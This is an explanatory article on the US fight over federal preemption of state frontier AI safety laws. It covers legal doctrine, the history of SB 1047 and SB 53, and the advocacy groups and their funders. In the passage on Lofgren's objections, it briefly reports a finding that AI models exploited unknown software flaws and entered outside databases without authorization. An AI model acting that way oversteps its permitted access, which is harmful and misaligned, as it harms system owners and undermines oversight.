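# AI Safety Organizations, State AI Laws and the Fight over Federal Preemption in the United States

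## How federal law can override state AI law

Since 2024, American organizations concerned about catastrophic risks from advanced AI have done much of their political work in state capitals. Three states have since passed the kind of law they wanted: California (SB 53, September 2025), New York (the RAISE Act, December 2025) and Illinois (SB 315, July 2026). All three laws require the companies that build the most powerful AI models to publish how they handle the risk of a disaster and to report serious incidents to government. Over the same period, Republicans in Congress and the Trump White House tried several times to stop states from regulating AI, and the safety organizations joined a much wider group in opposing these attempts.

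Congress and the White House sought preemption, the legal term for federal law overriding state law. Preemption is old and common in American government. Airlines, drug makers, banks and car manufacturers all work under some version of it, and much of the argument about AI is over which version to copy.

### Three routes to preemption

The Constitution's Supremacy Clause makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land" and binds state judges to it. A valid federal law therefore overrides a state law that conflicts with it. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* (2023), a primer for members of Congress, describes three ways this happens.

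Congress can override state law by saying so in a statute. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978, for example, forbids states to pass laws "related to a price, route, or service of an air carrier". In 1992 the Supreme Court relied on that phrase to stop states from enforcing guidelines on how airlines advertise fares.

Courts can also find a conflict where Congress wrote nothing about state law. Federal rules require a generic drug's label to match the brand-name drug's label. Patients harmed by generic drugs sued under state law, arguing that the labels should have carried stronger warnings. The Supreme Court rejected such claims in 2011 and 2013 because a manufacturer could not obey both a state duty to change the label and a federal duty to keep it the same. Federal law can also override a state law when it is possible to obey both, if the state law obstructs what Congress was trying to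 achieve.

The third route is occupation of a field. If federal regulation of a subject is pervasive enough, or the federal interest in it is dominant enough, courts infer that Congress left the states no room to regulate it, even with rules that agree with the federal ones. Nuclear safety is such a field, but states can still regulate nuclear plants for other reasons. In 1983 the Supreme Court let California delay new plants until there was a way to dispose of their spent fuel, because the state's reasons were economic.

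State AI laws have little federal AI regulation to conflict with, and federal law does not occupy the field. Opponents of these laws have therefore needed Congress to pass a clause that expressly preempts them, and the reach of such a clause depends heavily on its wording. A clause that preempts state laws "related to" a subject reaches any law with a real connection to it, while "covering", the term in the federal railroad safety statute, reaches much less. Courts have at times presumed that Congress did not mean to displace the states' traditional powers, but the Congressional Research Service notes that the Supreme Court has applied this presumption inconsistently, and several appeals courts now hold that it does not apply to express preemption clauses. A state therefore cannot count on a judge to read a broad clause narrowly.

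### Floors, ceilings and empty space

Preemption clauses differ in how much they let states regulate. Under floor preemption, the federal rule is a minimum, and stricter state laws stay in force. The Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, presents the Clean Air Act as the model for this approach in *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks* (2025). But the Act is only partly a floor, because it bars state emission standards for new cars unless the federal government grants California a waiver.

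Ceiling preemption bars stricter state laws too. The Federal Meat Inspection Act forbids state requirements "in addition to, or different than" the federal ones. In 2012 the Supreme Court relied on that wording to strike down California rules for slaughterhouses, although the slaughterhouses could have followed both sets of rules. A company that wants one set of national rules gains little from a floor, because it must still follow stricter state laws. People who expect the federal rules to be weak, or to go out of date quickly, have the most to fear from a ceiling.

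A middle option, which participants in the AI debate call one-for-one preemption, removes state law only on matters where the federal law sets its own requirements. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal think tank LawAI who favors safety regulation, gives an example in *AI Federalism* (2025). A federal bill that protected whistleblowers at AI companies and made developers publish safety information would cancel the parts of SB 53 that do those two things, but not state rules on other subjects, such as self-driving cars.

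Drafters often soften a preemption clause with a savings clause, a list of the kinds of state law that survive, but it protects less than it seems to. The savings clause in the federal car safety statute preserves liability under common law, the judge-made rules behind most injury suits. In 2000 the Supreme Court agreed that the statute's express preemption clause, read with that savings clause, did not block a suit over a car with no driver's airbag. But the Court still ruled that federal law barred the suit, because it conflicted with federal regulators' aim of giving manufacturers a choice of safety devices.

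Federal proposals to preempt state AI laws commonly exempt "generally applicable" laws, but it is unclear exactly what that phrase covers. Bullock (2025), in *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws*, is confident only that it describes laws that do not single out AI. SB 53 clearly singles out AI, so it would probably be preempted. Tennessee's ELVIS Act is harder to classify. It forbids copying a musician's voice with any technology, but legislators passed it in 2024 because AI had made the copying easy.

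In this debate, a moratorium is a ban on making or enforcing state AI laws for a fixed number of years. It rests on the same constitutional power as any other preemption, but it does not have to replace state laws with federal rules. The version that the House of Representatives passed in May 2025 included no such rules. Its defenders could point to the airline statute, which also reduced federal regulation while keeping the states out. Bullock answers that the airline statute covered fares, routes and services, and left states free to regulate airport zoning, lost luggage and the licensing of pilots. Bullock compares a clause covering AI in general to one covering airplanes in general.

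A better argument for early preemption, which Bullock grants some weight, is that premature rules for a new technology can become hard to undo. Most of the moratorium's supporters also said a federal framework would follow. But once the state laws are gone, the industry already has its relief, so Congress has less reason to write the framework.

### Pressure without a new statute

A president cannot override state AI laws alone. An executive order instructs executive branch officials, and, as Bullock explains in *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order* (2025), it cannot repeal a state statute. Federal agencies can preempt state law through regulations, but only where Congress has given them the authority. President Trump's December 2025 order on state AI laws therefore canceled none of them. It directed officials to look for lawsuits to bring and grants to withhold, the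 two main ways to pressure states without new legislation.

The lawsuits depend largely on the dormant Commerce Clause. The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate commerce among the states, and courts have long inferred from this power an unwritten limit on state laws that applies even when Congress has not acted. A state may not discriminate against out-of-state businesses to favor its own. Under *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), courts can also strike down a law that treats in-state and out-of-state businesses alike if its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" relative to its local benefits.

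Opponents of state AI laws rely on the Pike test, which weighs a law's burden on interstate commerce against its local benefits, because few of them contend that these laws favor local companies. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz argued in 2025 that bills such as the RAISE Act would burden the whole national market for little gain in safety. The Supreme Court's May 2023 decision in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* weakens their argument. California had banned the sale of meat from cruelly confined pigs wherever farmers raised them, and producers elsewhere complained that one state was dictating practice to the country. The producers lost by five votes to four. The Pike test survived, but Bullock thinks a court is unlikely to use it to overrule a legislature's judgment about whether a safety law is worth having.

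In an early internet case, a federal court struck down a New York law on adult material because publishers could not tell where their readers were. Harvard Law Review's *Executive Preemption and the Dormant Commerce Clause After Pataki and Paxton* (2026) argues that online companies can now adjust a service state by state instead of following one state's rule everywhere. This argument applies better to a chatbot's settings than to a frontier model, which a company trains once for every market, so the pork case is probably the stronger defense for frontier laws.

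Congress can also influence state AI laws by attaching conditions to the grants it gives states, though a state that dislikes the terms can refuse the money. The conditions must come from Congress rather than agency officials, relate to the purpose of the program, and be clear enough for a state to know what it is accepting. In November 2025, a federal court in Rhode Island ruled that the Department of Transportation could not make its grants depend on help with immigration enforcement. Bullock (2025), in *Legal Issues Raised by the Proposed Executive Order on AI Preemption*, treats that case as the nearest parallel to withholding federal money from states over their AI laws.

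The grant program at the center of the AI dispute is BEAD, a $42.45 billion broadband fund that Congress created in 2021. Daniel Cochrane and Jack Fitzhenry, whom Bullock quotes, observed that small conservative states with large rural populations need the money, while California and New York can afford to go without it. A threat to withhold the money is therefore weakest against two of the states that have passed frontier safety laws. Elsewhere the threat may work even if it is illegal, because a legislature may not want to wait years for a court to release its funds.

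### Getting a clause through the Senate

Most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to overcome a filibuster, in which a minority blocks a bill by refusing to end debate. Republicans held 53 seats in 2025, so an ordinary preemption bill needed at least seven Democratic votes, which its sponsors did not have.

Budget reconciliation is the main way around the filibuster. It is a procedure for bills on taxes, spending and debt that limits the time for debate, so a simple majority can pass them. The Byrd rule, named after Senator Robert Byrd of West Virginia, restricts what the majority can pass this way. Any senator can object to a provision as "extraneous" to the budget. A provision fails if it changes neither federal spending nor revenue, or if its effect on the budget is "merely incidental" to its effect on policy. The Senate's parliamentarian, a nonpartisan adviser on procedure, gives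 an opinion on whether the objection is sound. Setting the rule aside takes 60 votes.

A plain ban on state AI laws does not obviously belong in a budget, but tying it to a grant program makes it look more like a condition on spending. This is why the 2025 moratorium involved broadband money. The Center for American Progress attributes part of that proposal's confused drafting to the effort to fit budget rules.

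The other vehicle is a must-pass bill, one that Congress is under strong pressure to pass. The usual candidate is the yearly defense bill, the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA). It still needs 60 votes in the Senate, whereas a reconciliation bill needs only a simple majority. But a senator who objects to two pages on AI may have to vote against the entire defense bill, and leaders can add those pages late, when opponents have little time to organize.

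### What frontier safety laws regulate

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model trained with more than a legally set number of computing operations, usually 10^26. The laws place the heaviest duties on large frontier developers, which are companies that build such models and have high revenues. These laws address catastrophic risk, the chance that a model contributes to mass casualties or very large property damage, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon.

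*Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) explains the main duties. A safety framework is a document describing how a company evaluates and addresses catastrophic risks from its most advanced models. A model card is released with a particular model and reports its capabilities, limits and safety test results. Companies must also report critical safety incidents to government. An incident of this kind is, roughly, the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) or dangerous behavior by the model that signals a risk of catastrophe. Some proposals add a third-party audit, in which an outside body checks whether the company obeys the law and follows its own framework.

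Unlike frontier laws, most state AI laws regulate particular uses of AI, and they often bind whoever deploys the system. Center Forward's *Navigating a National Patchwork* (2026), a survey by a centrist policy group, describes California laws on companion chatbots, pornographic deepfakes and price-setting algorithms, and a 2024 Colorado law on automated decisions in hiring, housing, credit and health care. California's privacy regulations also cover automated decisions about consumers. Such rules can affect thousands of businesses, whereas a frontier law covers a handful of developers and applies regardless of how their customers use the model. A federal preemption clause covering "artificial intelligence" would apply to both kinds of law, so the safety organizations gained allies who had little interest in catastrophic risk.

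States can pass these laws without permission from Congress because they hold a general power to protect the health, safety and welfare of their residents. Just Security, an online law and policy journal, counts nearly 100 AI measures across 38 states. In Congress, a Senate group held nine forums with experts and a House task force produced 85 recommendations in December 2024, but neither led to a general federal AI statute. President Biden had set federal policy by executive order, which President Trump rescinded on his first day back in office in January 2025.

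## California's SB 1047 and the move to the statehouses, 2024 to early 2025

In 2023 the people most worried about catastrophic risks from AI mostly appealed to national governments and AI companies. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024), which reviewed SB 1047 for the lower house of California's legislature, cited two of their open letters. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, asked AI labs to pause training their largest models for six months, and asked governments to step in if the labs would not. In May the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. The White House obtained voluntary safety commitments from leading companies that July. In October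 President Biden signed an executive order that, among other things, required developers to report their safety tests of models trained with more than 10^26 operations.

Congress passed nothing comparable. The senators who had held the nine expert forums issued a report in May 2024. Pirate Wires' *The Forces Behind Scott Wiener's Steadfast Defense of SB 1047* describes the report approvingly, saying the senators largely advised against rushing to regulate AI models.

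Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, got the idea for a bill at "A.I. salons" in the city in 2023, according to *SB 1047 our side of the story*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten. That year he outlined a plan in SB 294, a bill that only stated an intention and could not yet become law. Under the plan, as his office described it, labs would test their most advanced models, tell the state how they would respond to any dangers they found, and pay for foreseeable damage.

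State Senator Scott Wiener introduced the full bill, SB 1047, in February 2024. In California an outside group can sponsor a bill, which usually means helping to draft it and lobbying for it. SB 1047's three sponsors were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund (the center's lobbying arm), the youth group Encode Justice, and Economic Security California Action, which works on economic policy. Wiener's office argued that California should act because Congress was "paralyzed" and the future of Biden's order was "in doubt".

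### What the bill required

The final text, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), applied to "covered models", which were those trained using more than 10^26 operations, with computing power that cost more than $100 million. In June 2024 the operations threshold was roughly ten times the computing power used to train any existing model. The bill also covered models made by fine-tuning a covered model (training it further on new data) using at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million. From 2027 a state agency could change the computing thresholds but not the dollar amounts.

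The bill aimed to prevent "critical harms". These included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They also included harm on that scale from a model that acted with little human supervision and did something that would be a crime if a person did it. The bill excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

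Before training a covered model, the developer had to protect it against theft and misuse and be able to shut it down fully, which meant stopping the training and every copy under the developer's control. The developer also had to write a safety and security protocol, an early form of what later laws call a safety framework. The protocol had to describe how the developer would test for critical harms and when it would order a shutdown, specifically enough for an outsider to check compliance. The developer had to publish the protocol, with redactions for trade secrets and public safety.

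Before release, the developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause or "materially enable" a critical harm, and keep records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests. If an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm remained, the bill would have prohibited releasing the model or using it for anything beyond training and testing. The bill set no numerical threshold for unreasonable risk. A court would have asked whether the developer took reasonable care, and could have considered the quality of the developer's protocol, whether the developer followed it, and how it compared with competitors' protocols. A weak protocol could therefore have become evidence against the developer.

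The bill would have required yearly outside audits of each developer's compliance from 2026, an annual statement of compliance signed by a senior executive, and reports of safety incidents to the state attorney general within 72 hours. Cloud providers would have had to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model. The bill would also have protected employees from retaliation if they told the state about concerns over critical harm, even if their employer had broken no law and the model was too small for the bill to cover.

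The attorney general could sue for damages and court orders. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the state could also seek a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the model's training compute, and up to 30 percent for later violations.

### How the bill changed before the vote

The first drafts were considerably stricter. The table compares the version that the Senate Judiciary Committee (2024) reviewed in April with the final one.

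| | Spring 2024 | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations, or similar performance | Over 10^26 operations and over $100 million |
| Main duty | Certify under penalty of perjury that the model has no hazardous capability, or adopt safeguards | Take reasonable care to avoid unreasonable risk |
| Oversight | A new Frontier Model Division | An existing agency, under a nine-member board |
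| Civil penalties | For any violation | Only for harm or imminent risk |
| Safety protocol | Goes to the state | Public, with redactions |

Most of the amendments that softened the bill came on August 15. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, described them in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. One replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care", the usual standard in injury law. Many of the changes followed requests from Anthropic, which had offered in July to support the bill if Wiener amended it. In KQED's *Pelosi Blasts California AI Bill Heading to Newsom's Desk as 'Ill-Informed'*, Wiener said the changes were largely meant to improve the bill's chances with lawmakers and Governor Gavin Newsom at a time of budget deficits.

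The final text still let the attorney general ask a court for an order before any harm occurred. KQED therefore overstated the concession when it reported that the attorney general could no longer sue over negligent safety practices before a catastrophe.

The Senate had passed an earlier version in May by 32 votes to 1. The Assembly passed the amended bill on August 28 by 48 to 16, and the Senate approved the changes the next day by 30 to 9.

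### Who stood on each side

AI researchers publicly disagreed about the bill. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, wrote in support of it with the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the law professor Lawrence Lessig. Andrew Ng, a Stanford professor and former Google executive, campaigned against it. Elon Musk called it "a tough call" but said California should probably pass the bill. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #40* cited polling in which 82 percent of California voters supported the bill's core provisions. However, the center's lobbying arm was a sponsor of the bill, and support for a summary of a bill often falls once voters hear opposing arguments.

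OpenAI and Meta opposed the bill, and Google raised concerns. Andreessen Horowitz (2024) told Wiener that it would hinder innovation and weaken America's technological lead. Anthropic (2024) came closest to support. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Newsom on August 21 that the benefits of the amended bill "likely outweigh its costs", but that the company was not certain of this.

Opposition from California Democrats in Congress probably gave Newsom more political cover. Eight House members, including Zoe Lofgren, Anna Eshoo and Ro Khanna, wrote to the governor on August 15. Nancy Pelosi, the former House speaker, called the bill "well-intentioned" but "ill-informed". San Francisco's mayor, London Breed, a longtime ally of Wiener, also asked for more work on it.

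### The objections and the replies

Ng mainly objected that the bill regulated a technology rather than its harmful applications. Regulating applications makes sense for hiring software, where the harm depends on how an employer uses the product. It works less well for biological weapons, because a terrorist will ignore rules about proper use and the developer is best placed to test the model beforehand. In a letter to Wiener published by House Science Committee Democrats (2024), Lofgren added that the bill neglected harms already occurring, such as discrimination and deepfakes. Wiener answered that California writes separate bills for separate problems, and the legislature did send Newsom more than a dozen other AI bills that year.

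Lofgren also argued that the science was too young. No standard tests existed to show whether a model could cause a critical harm, and the bill told developers to consider federal guidance that nobody had written yet. Amodei agreed that the field was immature, but he argued that because nobody knew the best methods, the state should let companies design their own protocols and give them a strong incentive to make the protocols work. He thought serious misuse might be possible within one to three years.

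Lofgren's point was strongest against the audits, since auditors would have had few settled standards for judging "reasonable care." The description of the risks as hypothetical is now harder to defend. *Trust but Verify*, a November 2026 report for the Carnegie Endowment by Ziosi and colleagues, said that AI models had exploited unknown software flaws and entered outside databases without authorization.

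The most technical dispute was over open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Critics said developers would have to build in a "kill switch", which would make it unsafe for any business to depend on a downloaded model. The sponsors and the Assembly committee answered that the shutdown requirement covered only copies the developer controlled, and the bill's text supports them.

The harder problem was who should be responsible when other people modified a model. The June version of the bill held the original developer responsible for modified copies until someone else had trained them with nearly a third of the computing power set as the original threshold. The Assembly committee doubted that anyone could guarantee the safety of such copies. It noted OpenAI's claim that a model's behavior begins to change after 50 to 100 training examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens (fragments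 of text), compared with a leaked figure of 13 trillion tokens for GPT-4's original training.

The August amendments required only reasonable care and exempted anyone who spent less than $10 million on fine-tuning. The exemption helped small companies that adapt models, but Meta, which releases its models' weights, would still have had to assess what strangers could do with a model after removing its safeguards. If a modified model could help build a weapon, the bill would probably have stopped Meta from releasing the weights. That may be the right result, but it would have hurt researchers and startups that rely on free models. Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) predicted that development of such models would move to another state. Moving might not have helped, because the sponsors understood the bill to apply to any company doing business in California.

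The last major objection was that the subject belonged to Congress. OpenAI (2024) argued that weapons risks were a national security matter for federal agencies, and that states should keep to subjects such as hiring bias and deepfakes. Lofgren and Eshoo said they had often defended California's laws, such as those on privacy and car emissions, against federal preemption, but that the state should defer in this case.

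Wiener replied that OpenAI had not criticized "a single provision of the bill", as Silicon Republic reported in *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). He also told CalMatters (2024) that the bill only required testing that companies had already promised Biden they would do. Amodei conceded that federal action might be best in theory, but doubted it would come in time. OpenAI's letter had cited three bills in Congress, all of which the company supported, as evidence of federal progress. None became law before that Congress ended in January 2025.

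### The veto

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. In the veto message, Newsom (2024) objected that a test based on size and cost could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. The governor also objected that the bill applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system, whether or not anyone was using it in a high-risk setting. Newsom wrote that any law should rest on evidence about where AI capabilities were heading.

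Meeting the first objection would require a broader law, while meeting the second would require a narrower one. Wiener complained about this conflict in *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, and said the governor's office had not raised these criticisms while the bill could still be amended. The size threshold cannot have been decisive for Newsom, because he signed SB 53 a year later with a similar threshold. The liability and the power to block a release, which SB 53 lacks, are likelier reasons for the veto, although Newsom mentioned neither in his message.

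But Newsom also rejected the arguments that there was no problem to solve and that California had no role in national security risks. He wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did not act. The legislature did not try to override the veto, which would have taken 54 votes in the Assembly, six more than the bill had received.

### From liability to transparency

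When he vetoed the bill, Newsom asked a group of experts to propose a better approach. The group was led by the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley. It published a draft in March 2025 and the final *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June. The report endorsed no particular bill but recommended that developers disclose their safety practices, that the state protect whistleblowers and outside researchers who test models, and that companies report dangerous incidents. It also advised lawmakers to combine computing power with other measures when setting thresholds for regulation.

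The group called this approach "trust but verify". Ziosi and colleagues explain it as a response to a dilemma. Lawmakers who act before they have enough evidence may lock in bad rules, but waiting for more may leave the public exposed. Companies know the most about their models, so the state lets them design their own precautions but requires them to disclose enough for others to check. Lawmakers can then use what they learn to write stricter rules if needed. The approach also met Newsom's demand for evidence, because the law would produce some.

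Meanwhile, the federal policies that opponents of SB 1047 had cited were disappearing. President Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, ending the duty to report safety tests, and three days later signed a new order on removing barriers to American leadership in AI. Newsom's veto message had also cited forthcoming guidance from the U.S. AI Safety Institute, a federal testing body. In June the administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The end of the Biden order made it much harder to persuade state legislators that Washington was already dealing with the problem, but it did not start the move to the states, since Wiener had predicted trouble for the order a year earlier.

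Wiener and the sponsors responded by basing their next bill, SB 53, on the expert group's recommendations, according to his office's *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*. SB 53 dropped SB 1047's ban on unreasonably risky releases, shutdown requirement, audits and liability provisions. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, attributed the weakening to industry lobbying, but the veto had also shown how much the governor would accept.

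Amodei had written in his 2024 letter that transparency had "very few downsides", and that SB 1047's backers had attracted needless opposition by paying too little attention to the bill's burdens until late in the process. He thought the main weakness of transparency alone was that a company could publish a very weak safety plan and face only public disapproval. He therefore wanted stronger incentives as well, and named liability as one option.

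AI companies still had reason to worry about the states after the veto. Lawmakers in the country's most populous state had passed the bill by large majorities despite opposition from OpenAI, Meta and senior members of Congress, and any other legislature could try to do the same. In its March 2025 proposals for the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, OpenAI asked the federal government to preempt state AI laws.

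## The organizations behind the state bills, and their funding

After the veto of SB 1047, two of its three sponsors, Encode Justice (now Encode) and Economic Security California Action, sponsored another frontier AI bill, SB 53, with a newer group, the Secure AI Project. Other organizations worked on legal analysis, advertising and the fight in Washington. The table lists eight of the most active organizations.

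| Organization | Origins and leaders | Part in the main bills |
|---|---|---|
| Encode | 2020; Sneha Revanur, founder and president | Co-sponsored SB 1047 and SB 53; sponsored the RAISE Act |
| Center for AI Safety Action Fund | Lobbying arm of a research center that Dan Hendrycks co-founded in 2022 | Co-sponsored SB 1047 |
| Economic Security California Action | State branch of the Economic Security Project; Teri Olle | Co-sponsored SB 1047 and SB 53 |
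| Secure AI Project | Nick Beckstead and Thomas Woodside | Co-sponsored SB 53; lobbied in Republican states |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) | Late 2023; Brad Carson and Eric Gastfriend | Campaigns against preemption |
| Alliance for Secure AI | 2025; Brendan Steinhauser | Advertised during the moratorium fight |
| Future of Life Institute | 2014; Max Tegmark and others | Wrote the 2023 pause letter; supported SB 1047 |
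| LawAI | Began as the Legal Priorities Project; Christoph Winter | Analyzes preemption proposals |

Few of these groups publish their size. Encode had three full-time employees when SB 53 became law, according to *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California’s AI safety law* (Goldman, 2025). Revanur, who started Encode at 15, was still in college and was not one of the three.

Revanur first worried that courts and other institutions would rely on biased or unreliable software, and Encode did not initially focus on catastrophic risks. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a career-advice nonprofit that focuses on AI risk, she said that using ChatGPT as a first-year student changed her mind. She now fears that society underestimates what AI will be able to do. Encode still works on deepfake pornography and companion chatbots, which gives it contacts among parents' groups and social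 conservatives.

Economic Security California Action, which works on economic power, also came to AI legislation from another field. SB 53 includes a plan for CalCompute, a publicly owned cloud computing platform that would be housed within the University of California if possible, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee. A public alternative to the big cloud companies fits the organization's work, regardless of its views on the risk from AI-designed weapons.

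The groups focused on catastrophic risk are few and closely connected. Nathan Calvin, the lawyer who explained SB 1047's amendments for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, joined Encode in 2024 and became its general counsel. Harvard's Berkman Klein Center describes him as "a central figure" behind SB 53. The podcast episode *Thomas Woodside (Secure AI Project)* introduces Woodside as another lead advocate for the law.

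### Who does what

Sponsoring a bill in California gives an outside group a place in the negotiations. Revanur says Encode used that place to make SB 53 cover models that a company runs only internally, a provision industry lobbyists wanted to remove. Encode also had to give up third-party audits. Sponsors have reason to exaggerate their role, but Revanur told 80,000 Hours that SB 53 was no "against-all-odds victory", because Newsom's expert group had supplied the bill's main ideas and newer AI models had already made legislators nervous.

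Groups usually have less access in other states. Encode did sponsor New York's RAISE Act, according to Drew's *Two State AI Laws to Watch* in The Information. In Republican states, Encode and the Secure AI Project hired local lobbyists. The two groups retained the same Nebraska law firm within days of each other in January 2026, according to public records cited in the Washington Examiner's *Red-state AI regulation push has links to the Left* (2026). By mid-March, they had spent nearly $50,000 on lobbying there, not counting staff time. Days after they registered their lobbyists, a Republican legislator introduced a bill requiring AI companies to publish safety plans. Republicans in Utah and Tennessee introduced similar bills after the groups hired lobbyists there.

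The Washington Examiner treats this timing as a sign of coordination, and the shared law firm supports that reading. The timing is weaker evidence that the groups persuaded reluctant Republicans to act, because organizations often hire lobbyists when they already know a bill is coming. The Secure AI Project also says much of the interest comes from legislators who approach it.

LawAI supplies legal analysis, which is most valuable when a bill's text changes at the last minute. One Sunday in June 2025, Senators Ted Cruz and Marsha Blackburn agreed on a softened version of the proposed moratorium, with exemptions for state laws on child safety and performers' likenesses. That night, faster than most senators' offices could have, LawAI produced an analysis showing that the exemptions might not protect those laws. Advocacy groups sent it to Senate leaders on Monday, according to *Who really won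 the moratorium fight?*, an issue of the AI policy newsletter Transformer.

ARI focuses on Washington and on bringing other people's opposition there. More than 200 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against the preemption clause in a federal bill called the Great American AI Act. A Massachusetts Democrat and an Ohio Republican led the letter, and ARI publicized it. MacKenzie, in *Over 200 State Lawmakers Call on Congress*, adds that ARI, Encode, Public Citizen and other groups collected thousands of petitions from Massachusetts voters. Adam Billen, Encode's co-executive director, supports such campaigns by running monthly calls for hundreds of allies. State attorneys general have sent Congress joint letters against preemption through the National Association of Attorneys General.

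Polling gives legislators a reason to think a vote is politically safe. In Utah, Encode commissioned a poll that found broad support for the safety bill, then quoted the results in mass text messages urging voters to contact their representatives. In Tennessee, Encode and the Secure AI Project run Tennesseans for AI Safety, which relies heavily on a similar poll. These polls have the same weakness as the polling that SB 1047's supporters cited, but they may still help a legislator decide whether to defy the White House.

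The Alliance for Secure AI, led by the Republican strategist Brendan Steinhauser, spent six figures on its first ad campaign, which targeted the Washington area in June 2025 while the Senate was considering the moratorium. It made separate spots for the left and the right. One showed Cruz, the moratorium's chief Senate sponsor, asking Elon Musk about the odds of "killer robots annihilating humanity", according to The Hill's *New AI safety group launches ad buy to build right-left alliance* (2025).

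Some of the lobbying in Washington has nothing to do with the states. Encode takes credit for a provision in the 2025 defense act stating that launching a nuclear weapon must always require positive human action by the president. Its staff learned from that work how the defense bill moves through Congress, which became useful when supporters of preemption tried to pass it through the same bill.

The Midas Project, a small watchdog founded by Tyler Johnston, accused OpenAI in February 2026 of breaking SB 53 when it released a coding model. OpenAI disputed this, saying its own safety criteria were ambiguous. Fortune (2026) quoted Calvin, who rejected that explanation.

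### Charities, lobbying nonprofits and political committees

Tax and election law determine what each organization can do. A charity under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code can offer its donors a tax deduction, but it may spend only a limited part of its money on lobbying and may not support or oppose candidates.

A lobbying nonprofit, organized under section 501(c)(4), may lobby without limit and may take part in elections as long as that is not its main activity. Donors cannot deduct their gifts to it from their taxable income. Neither a charity nor a lobbying nonprofit generally has to disclose its donors to the public.

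Political committees exist to influence elections. A super PAC may raise and spend unlimited amounts if it does not coordinate with candidates, and it must disclose its donors. But if one of those donors is a lobbying nonprofit, the public may never learn who gave the nonprofit the money.

An organization that wants to do several of these things usually sets up more than one legal body. The Center for AI Safety does research as a charity and lobbies through its Action Fund. ARI is a lobbying nonprofit. Its president, Carson, co-founded another, Public First Action, which has ties to three political committees, one for each party and one bipartisan (Axios, *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*, 2026). In January 2026 Encode made a $10,000 gift, which a charity could not legally have made, to the campaign of Doug Fiefia, the Republican who introduced the Utah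 bill days later.

The AI industry uses the same structure. Leading the Future, a super PAC that opposes most state regulation of AI, has a nonprofit offshoot called Build American AI. The offshoot runs advertisements about legislation and does not have to name its donors, according to Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025).

### Who pays

The best-known funder is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until late 2025. Most of the money it gives away comes from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. It grew out of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money. Many effective altruists prioritize reducing risks that could kill very large numbers of people, including risks from advanced AI.

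Open Philanthropy recommended $3 million over two years for ARI's general costs. Impala, a database of nonprofit finances, lists a $2.9 million grant to ARI from the Open Philanthropy Action Fund, which is probably much of the same money. Other supporters ARI names include its two founders and the Omidyar Network, created by eBay founder Pierre Omidyar. In *Steering AI Policy in the Right Direction*, ARI says it accepts no money from for-profit corporations or from abroad.

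Encode has depended more on Omidyar than on Moskovitz. Revanur told Politico in 2023 that Omidyar's philanthropies were Encode's main source of funds. The Washington Examiner found that later tax filings showed continued grants from funders linked to Omidyar and to major Democratic donors. The Secure AI Project does not disclose its donors. Beckstead, who leads the project, spent seven years at Open Philanthropy, and the project's policy director also worked there. Their careers make a connection to the same donors plausible but do not prove one.

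The Future of Life Institute has a separate source of wealth. In 2021, Vitalik Buterin, a co-creator of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, gave it tokens worth hundreds of millions of dollars on paper. Elon Musk had given it $10 million in 2015.

With so few large donors, a group that fails to win them over may not survive. The Center for AI Policy, which lobbied Congress for strict federal controls, appealed for funding in 2025. Green-Lowe, its executive director, wrote that traditional donors had declined to keep funding it and that it would close without new money within 30 days. This suggests that the donors do not fund every form of AI safety advocacy and that their preferences strongly influence which forms are heard.

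### The charge of a manufactured movement

Criticism of these donors began before the state campaigns. In 2023 Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The article warned that the fellows' focus on an AI apocalypse could push aside other concerns and help leading AI companies with ties to the network. The network does have ties to Anthropic. Moskovitz was an early investor, and Holden Karnofsky, a former head of Open Philanthropy, later joined the company.

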